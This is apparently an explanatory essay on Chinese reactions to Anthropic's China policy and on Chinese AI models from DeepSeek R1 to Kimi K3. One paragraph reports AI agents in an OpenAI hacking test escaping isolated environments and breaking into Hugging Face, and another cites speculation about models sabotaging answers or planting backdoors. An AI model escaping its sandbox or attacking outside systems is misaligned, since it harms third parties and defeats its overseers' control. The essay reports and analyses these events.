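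Programmers on the forum V2EX noticed that Anthropic had described China as one of several "adversarial nations". In the thread *大家怎么看待 A 社最新发文* ("What do people think of Anthropic's latest statement?"), started by qrcoderlwq (2025), the user Neoth argued that American law would not stop Anthropic from stealing secrets from customers from such nations, giving them worse answers or planting back doors in their code. Another reply called the ban good news. When one user was surprised by the label, another answered that it came from the US government.

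Neoth had no evidence of sabotage, but there were later firmer grounds for suspicion of Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* describes reports in 2026 of hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could flag users who were in China or connected with a Chinese laboratory. An Anthropic employee called it an experiment to prevent account abuse. Alibaba told its staff to stop using the tool. The code was much milder than the attacks Neoth had imagined, though Anthropic had hidden it.

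Anthropic's worry about distillation also had some basis, at least by its own count. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory* lists Anthropic's 2026 report, *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, with a note naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and citing more than 16 million conversations from over 24,000 fake accounts. Chinese demand for Claude continued. Osawa wrote in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that large Chinese technology companies and start-ups were still getting round the rules when Anthropic began asking some customers for identity documents and a photograph of themselves.

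Chinese readers were interested in more than Anthropic's hostility to China. In the first months of 2026, Zhihu Frontier, Zhihu's selective English newsletter, gave prominent space to ordinary business news about the company. The title of the 9 February issue mentioned Anthropic's promise to keep advertisements out of Claude; 无限研究所 recalls that Anthropic also mocked ChatGPT's advertisements in a Super Bowl commercial and that Altman called it an authoritarian company. The 13 April issue covered Anthropic's ban on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, under a subtitle about platforms "tightening control". A week later the newsletter reported that OpenAI had questioned Anthropic's revenue. These headings show which topics Zhihu chose to promote abroad, but not whose side its users took.

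Some Chinese companies even saw Anthropic as a model, and a company could learn from its business while objecting to its politics. TMTPost's *Anthropic的中国门徒* ("Anthropic's Chinese disciples"), from July 2026, argued that Anthropic had shown them a way to succeed without copying OpenAI.

### The argument over what counts as safety

On 14 May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper urging Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". A research centre at Fudan University made a more careful criticism of a policy essay by Amodei. It treated his proposals as policy advice that also served the company, because a reputation for safety reassures investors and strengthens Anthropic's position in a crowded market.

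In July OpenAI had the kind of accident that such essays warn about. It had set about 1,200 AI agents to work on a test of hacking skills, and some got out of their isolated environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ChinaTalk, state-led accounts on Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and about Hugging Face turning to a Chinese model for help. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 after the safety filters of commercial models got in the way of its investigation. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, from Z.ai, a company that grew out of Tsinghua's GLM project. It seems to have been more useful for working out what had happened than for stopping the attack.

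Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, took the danger seriously and did not treat the incident as a national victory. He was struck by the agents' persistence, since they could keep trying after thousands of failures and needed to succeed only once. He recommended strictly limiting what agents can reach and shutting them down automatically when they behave strangely. He also distrusted American suppliers and warned companies against relying on a model they could not run themselves.

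A commentary that August by Yuyuan Tantian, a channel under the state broadcaster CCTV, was about who gets to define the danger. In extracts translated by ChinaTalk, the channel accused the United States of calling cheaper, more open Chinese models "safety threats" when they are really competitors. It argued that if an American company writes the rules, its rivals will always be judged unsafe, and it asked for a scientific definition that both countries could accept. Such a definition would be useful but would not settle the dispute, because Anthropic objects to what the Chinese government might do with a powerful model as well as to how the model behaves.

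Amodei repeated that objection on 12 September 2026. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which People's Daily reprinted from Global Times, quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. He wanted restrictions that would widen the American lead over the next three to five years, when he expected AI to matter most geopolitically. He also accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

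Xiang thought this was contradictory, though strictly it isn't, because a government might want a larger lead before it negotiates. But Xiang had found a practical weakness in the plan, since the restrictions give China a reason to distrust the partner it is supposed to cooperate with.

Other critics focused on Anthropic's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect the company from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, argued that an AI company becomes more valuable when governments see it as strategic infrastructure. Restrictions on Chinese competitors would help Anthropic, but it had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in expected sales to Chinese-owned firms, which is hard to explain by commercial interest alone.

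### Liu Shengyu's post

About a day after Amodei's essay appeared, the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu published a personal essay on WeChat, *我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天* ("I have to bury my talent in yesterday"). Liu had joined DeepSeek in April 2025. He wrote kernels, the small programs that tell a graphics chip how to do a model's calculations, and had written the main attention kernel for the company's V4.1 model. Most of the essay, which 华尔街见闻 reprinted, is about losing this work. Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he did within six months or a year. He expected to keep a job, but as the "mecha pilot" of AI agents instead of a craftsman. He compared himself to a skilled knitter who has to switch to a machine and may still knit better than the competition, but has lost the quiet afternoons by the window.

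Liu knew that better kernels would speed up the models that were going to replace him. He kept writing kernels because he enjoyed it and because other companies would carry on even if he stopped.

Near the end, Liu said that society might move towards communism, with higher living standards for everybody, or towards the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies keep the best technology for a small elite. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI cheaply and openly to everyone. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted that he was exaggerating. He said he worked at DeepSeek, which releases its models openly, partly to prevent a company from keeping AI for itself.

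The essay had more than 100,000 readers on WeChat and reached first place on Zhihu's hot list. Zhihu committed money to the fund that bought a stake in DeepSeek in the same month, but the essay was already popular enough on WeChat to explain its ranking without favouritism.

Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes the reaction on Zhihu, on Xiaohongshu and in the comments under the essay as overwhelmingly supportive. Commenters praised DeepSeek's inclusive vision, dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmist and called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". Zhang combines remarks from all three places, so none of these phrases can be attributed specifically to Zhihu.

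Liu's account suggests that Zhihu may have been calmer. In a follow-up note the next day, he complained that most people had focused on the passage about Anthropic, when he had meant the essay as a farewell to writing kernels by hand. Many commenters on WeChat compared Anthropic's and DeepSeek's attitudes to openness, and some on Xiaohongshu described the essay as DeepSeek's counterattack. He thought the highest-ranked Zhihu answers were decent, and joked that the site's users had good reading comprehension. A writer is likely to approve of readers who take his side, so his praise is weak evidence that the answers were balanced. Neither Liu nor Irene Zhang mentions a Zhihu answer that defended Anthropic.

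The story that the essay was a counterattack on Anthropic spread anyway. NetEase's *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026), a commentary from the news site Guancha, quoted a remark that Chinese models had begun to hit back through an engineer instead of a public relations department. It also linked the essay to reports that Nvidia and Palantir were restricting their use of Claude because Anthropic stored customers' prompts for 30 days, a subject Liu had not raised. The timing made a reply to Amodei seem plausible, but Liu said the political passage came from scattered thoughts he had been having for some time. He stood by his preference for open AI and, IT Home reported, said the passage was his own opinion, not his employer's.

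Readers also disagreed about censorship. In the version Irene Zhang translated, Liu breaks off his description of communism because he is worried about getting past the censors. Liu later said he had stopped because he did not know enough about the subject, and that foreign readers had imagined the rest. He would have had reason to say this whether or not it was true. The aside is missing from 华尔街见闻's reprint of the essay, though it is unclear who removed it or why.

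Irene Zhang thinks the anger comes partly from disappointment. According to Zhang, Chinese AI researchers grew up in an international field and assumed that their American colleagues shared their technical ambitions and commercial good sense. Now they are finding that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Zhang also argues that Chinese observers have trouble accepting that such beliefs are sincere and look for financial motives instead. At a conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance, who asked whether there was really nothing more to it.

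That is one conversation, but Xiao, Liu Shaoshan and the Fudan researchers also looked for commercial motives. An exception is Yuyuan Tantian, which accepts in its commentary that Anthropic "genuinely believes it is right" and considers that lack of self-doubt the greatest danger. If this view spreads, evidence that Amodei means what he says will do little to reassure people in China.

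## DeepSeek and the reopened question of catching up, 2025 to 2026

According to ChinaTalk, people in Chinese AI rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, when it released its V3 model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) links R1 to the chipmaker Nvidia's one-day loss on the American stock market, the largest any company had suffered there. Zhihu later included "How to evaluate the DeepSeek R1 and R1-Zero models" among its ten questions of 2025.

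### What R1 changed

R1-Zero, the less famous of the two models, was the experiment. DeepSeek began with the version of V3 that had only learned to predict text, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers. The training software rewarded the correct ones and scored each answer against the rest of its group:

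*advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

In DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, if one answer in four is right, that answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the right answer more likely and that in the others less likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard. The method does not need the second model that older methods trained to judge how well the first was doing.

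DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked solutions to imitate, yet reported that the model's accuracy on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on a small set of readable examples first, then put it through further rounds of training.

ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) described R1-Zero as the more important model. It scored 14% on the foundation's visual puzzles, almost as much as R1's 15.8%, which suggests that the human examples had improved readability more than reasoning ability. Chinese researchers and investors reached a similar view at a closed meeting on 26 January, which ChinaTalk translated. They were most surprised that a model could learn to reason without supervised examples, and less so by R1's low cost or open release.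 They limited the claim to logical tasks, which is sensible because a computer can check a sum but not the quality of an essay.

How original this was depends on what counts as the discovery. OpenAI's o1 model had shown in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning, but OpenAI kept the method secret. DeepSeek therefore knew that the goal was reachable, just as Chinese teams had known after ChatGPT, but it still had to find a working method, which it then published. R1 was far more influential than any Chinese model of 2023. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the computer scientist Huan Sun called it "quite influential" and suggested that it might have inspired nearly all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

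The claims about cost were weaker. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* repeats the figure of $5.576 million for training V3 and puts it at 1% to 5% of the cost of similar products. DeepSeek got that number by multiplying the chip hours of the final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and earlier research, so comparing it with an American laboratory's total spending is misleading. DeepSeek later said that training R1 from V3 cost another $294,000. The participants in the January meeting thought that computing power still mattered, and DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800, a chip made to comply with the first American export rules.

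R1 may also have depended on American models. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek said that it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic text. It admitted that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 might have learned indirectly. That is believable, since such text was common on the web by 2024, but it is the company's own account and covers only the first stage of training. The question matters because a model can improve by copying a stronger model's output. DeepSeek showed this when it trained small Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, and they reasoned better than a small model that had gone through reinforcement learning itself.

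### DeepSeek writes on Zhihu

On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek ended its week of software releases with a Zhihu article explaining how it served V3 and R1 to users. It posted the article from a newly opened official account and put an English version on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Zhihu version drew more than 5,000 likes and nearly 600 comments.

V3 and R1 are sparse because each layer sends each token to only eight of 256 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters. If a server handles 1,000 tokens at once, each expert receives about 31 on average, so the chip spends much of its time fetching the experts' parameters from memory and little of it calculating.

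DeepSeek solved this by spreading the experts over many servers. Each chip holds just a few experts and receives the tokens meant for them from all the other chips. It can therefore process large batches, which suits graphics chips, and has fewer parameters to fetch. But the chips must constantly exchange data, so DeepSeek split each batch in two to let them work on one half while the other was in transit. It also balanced the load, because one overloaded chip would delay the rest.

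The article's best-known number, 545%, is a hypothetical profit expressed as a percentage of cost. Over 24 hours DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each, which comes to $87,072 at $2 per chip per hour. If it had charged R1's price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027. The difference is 545% of the cost, but companies normally state profit margin as a percentage of revenue, which here would be about 85%. As a report on Wenxuecity pointed out, real revenue was far lower, because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. The calculation also left out the cost of training.

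DeepSeek's engineering was easier to verify than its profit. Two months later, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described an open-source system that nearly matched the speeds DeepSeek had reported. It ran on 96 Nvidia H100 chips and produced 22,300 output tokens per second per server, at a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. That cost again works out to $2 per chip per hour, and the H100 is a better chip than the H800, but the result is still good evidence that DeepSeek could serve its models cheaply.

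勃潺 (2025), in *DeepSeek知乎披露开源周数据 理论利润率达545%*, quoted two Zhihu users on the week's releases. The algorithm engineer "刘聪NLP" thought DeepSeek was as important as OpenAI. The programmer 平凡 wrote that a foreign AI company could hardly have done this work. This is hard to judge because the leading American companies don't publish how they run their models, and the LMSYS result shows that outsiders could do much the same once they knew the method. 勃潺 also thought the releases had answered Western suspicions that DeepSeek understated its training costs. The releases made low costs more plausible, but confirming them would require a full set of accounts.

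### How users tested DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6

By 2026 Zhihu users had many Chinese models to compare. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, within days of the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI releasing Kimi K2.6. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that the larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Zhihu Frontier's *From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K2.6* summarises tests of both models by the user toyama nao.

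toyama nao tested V4 Pro on programming projects at two effort settings, "high" and "max". On "high" it reliably completed four whole engineering tasks. On "max" it consistently beat GLM-5.1, the previous Chinese leader, and came much closer to Anthropic's Claude Opus. It usually reasoned at length, wrote the code in one go and then tested it, which avoided many of the small errors that come from redesigning a program halfway through. It sometimes strayed from the task, and its program structure and interfaces were untidy. "Max" used few extra tokens but called tools and read files up to 60% more, so its main drawback was that it took longer. The smaller V4 Flash did well on easier tasks, but its results ranged from perfect to unusable depending on the prompt.

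Toyama nao judged that K2.6 had regained first place among Chinese models for reasoning, though its cost per unit had risen from 21 to 27 (Zhihu Frontier doesn't give the unit). Without extended reasoning, it solved simple problems in a few thousand tokens but needed 20,000 to 30,000 for hard ones, more than the test's limit of 15,000. With extended reasoning, some answers passed a limit of 80,000. Toyama nao could not fully evaluate the answers that ran over, and thought this partly explained K2.6's low median scores. Such limits are fair for measuring what a model can do within a token budget. They are less useful for measuring what it can do at all, because they don't distinguish an answer that needed 81,000 tokens from one that would have failed at any length.

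Tabbit's *DeepSeek V4 Logic Evaluation* (2026) describes another Zhihu test, without naming the tester, that ranked V4 Pro well ahead of other Chinese models in logic. V4 Pro followed instructions almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and at its best it matched K2.6 on long chains of reasoning. But it tended to solve puzzles by trying every possibility in turn, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus found the underlying pattern. In this test "max" often used two or three times as many tokens as "high" for the same accuracy, so toyama nao's finding about cost probably doesn't extend beyond programming.

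Some users tested models at home. Jon.Xiao ran a small Qwen model from Alibaba on a laptop-class graphics card with 8 GB of memory and got about 16 tokens a second, even in a long conversation. Lynn reported that another version made 69 of 72 software-tool calls correctly and beat the paid services of five Chinese companies. With only 72 trials, the true success rate could be from about 88% to 99%, so a narrow lead over a rival would be weak evidence that the model was better.

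These tests are useful because the testers describe how a model fails, which a leaderboard seldom does. But each test relies on one person's choice of tasks, and the English digest does not include the tasks, so its readers cannot repeat them. Independent figures for V4 Flash at least agree about its value. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the July version above a larger Chinese model, MiniMax M3. He thought V4 Flash might be the best value available at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens.

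### How close the models were

In a thread about Tencent's Hy3, the user dreaaim argued that technology no longer protected the leaders in foundation models. In dreaaim's account, DeepSeek contributed the methods in early 2025. Alibaba's Qwen dominated at first, then GLM and MiniMax became competitive again, ByteDance joined them, and now even Tencent had caught up. The unnamed logic tester's results fit this account, with Hy3 and V4 Flash each doing better on some tests. But dreaaim was describing how Chinese companies had caught up with one another, mostly by using published methods, which doesn't prove that they could catch a company that keeps its methods secret.

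Broader measurements also showed a small gap with the American leaders. Meinhardt and colleagues found that in early December 2025, the best models from four Chinese companies were tied for first place with the leading American ones on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Among open-weight models, 22 Chinese releases ranked above OpenAI's best. The top one, GLM-4.6, led OpenAI's by 74 points, so voters would prefer its answer about 60% of the time. Chinese developers also accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%.

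Meinhardt and colleagues warned that companies can game such leaderboards and that many models do worse in independent tests than in tests run by their makers. Downloads measure something different, since people may choose a model because it is free and good enough. Zhihu's December 2025 ranking of AI products by its users included Claude and ChatGPT alongside Chinese products, so at least some users evidently thought the American products were worth getting around the restrictions for.

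### Chips

The usual argument against parity is about chips. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Chinese chips means rewriting and retesting much of it. Zhihu Frontier had mentioned DeepSeek's V4 in a headline as early as January, and by April some people attributed the long wait for it to a move to Huawei's chips. The user 尙禾 expected any such move to be gradual. Nvidia's advantage had built up over many years, and training on Chinese chips had reportedly been unstable. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were buying more Chinese chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, but they still used Nvidia's.

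The delay was poor evidence, because a model can be late for many reasons and DeepSeek had confirmed none of them. The rest of the argument is more convincing. A company can move some customer requests to Chinese chips and move them back if something goes wrong, whereas a training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

Shortages of computing power also affected customers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and TMTPost reported that demand had nearly exhausted its servers within 48 hours. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. Sudden success can overload any company, so this does not show how much export controls mattered. But TMTPost also listed computing power, capital and data as advantages that Chinese companies could not copy just by focusing on the right products.

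### Kimi K3 and after

K3 was the strongest evidence yet that China was catching up. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes K3 as the first open model to beat every closed one in WebDev Arena, where people judge websites without knowing which model built them. But WebDev Arena tests only website building, and Moonshot AI acknowledged in *Kimi K3* that the model still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

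The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 about six months behind the leaders. An early, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, placed it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If that score is right, K3 was part of a steady improvement by Chinese laboratories that the analysts had underestimated, not a sudden leap. Mowshowitz's estimate is much shorter than the two years Zhang Junlin estimated after ChatGPT, though he and Zhang judged the gap in different ways.

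K3's design was largely Moonshot's own. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls it essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot had released the year before. The one new component, which compresses the experts' calculations, is essentially the same as in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Raschka compares the idea to multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024. By this stage ideas were moving in both directions, and the evidence no longer supported the old complaint that Chinese laboratories only copied American designs.

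The harder objection is that K3 relied on distillation. Anthropic had already accused both Moonshot and DeepSeek of the practice, and Mowshowitz thought K3 "somewhat distilled". A model with an original design can still be distilled, because distillation means training on another model's outputs. If K3 relied heavily on it, Moonshot would find it easier to follow the leading laboratories than to pass them, and would suffer if they blocked access to their models. But nobody outside the company can tell how much of K3's ability came from distillation, which cannot account for the engineering needed to train and run a model of that size.

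Publishing a model's weights also doesn't mean that everyone can run it. Smol AI, an automated news digest that lists Zhihu Frontier among its sources, reported that running K3 for customers takes at least 64 advanced chips. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which followed with 2.4 trillion parameters, also needed a lot of hardware. Early tests put it level with Claude Opus 4.7. For most Zhihu users, a smaller model such as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 was more practical. It scored highest among models of its size on several benchmarks, and users soon argued about whether it was reliable enough for real programming work.
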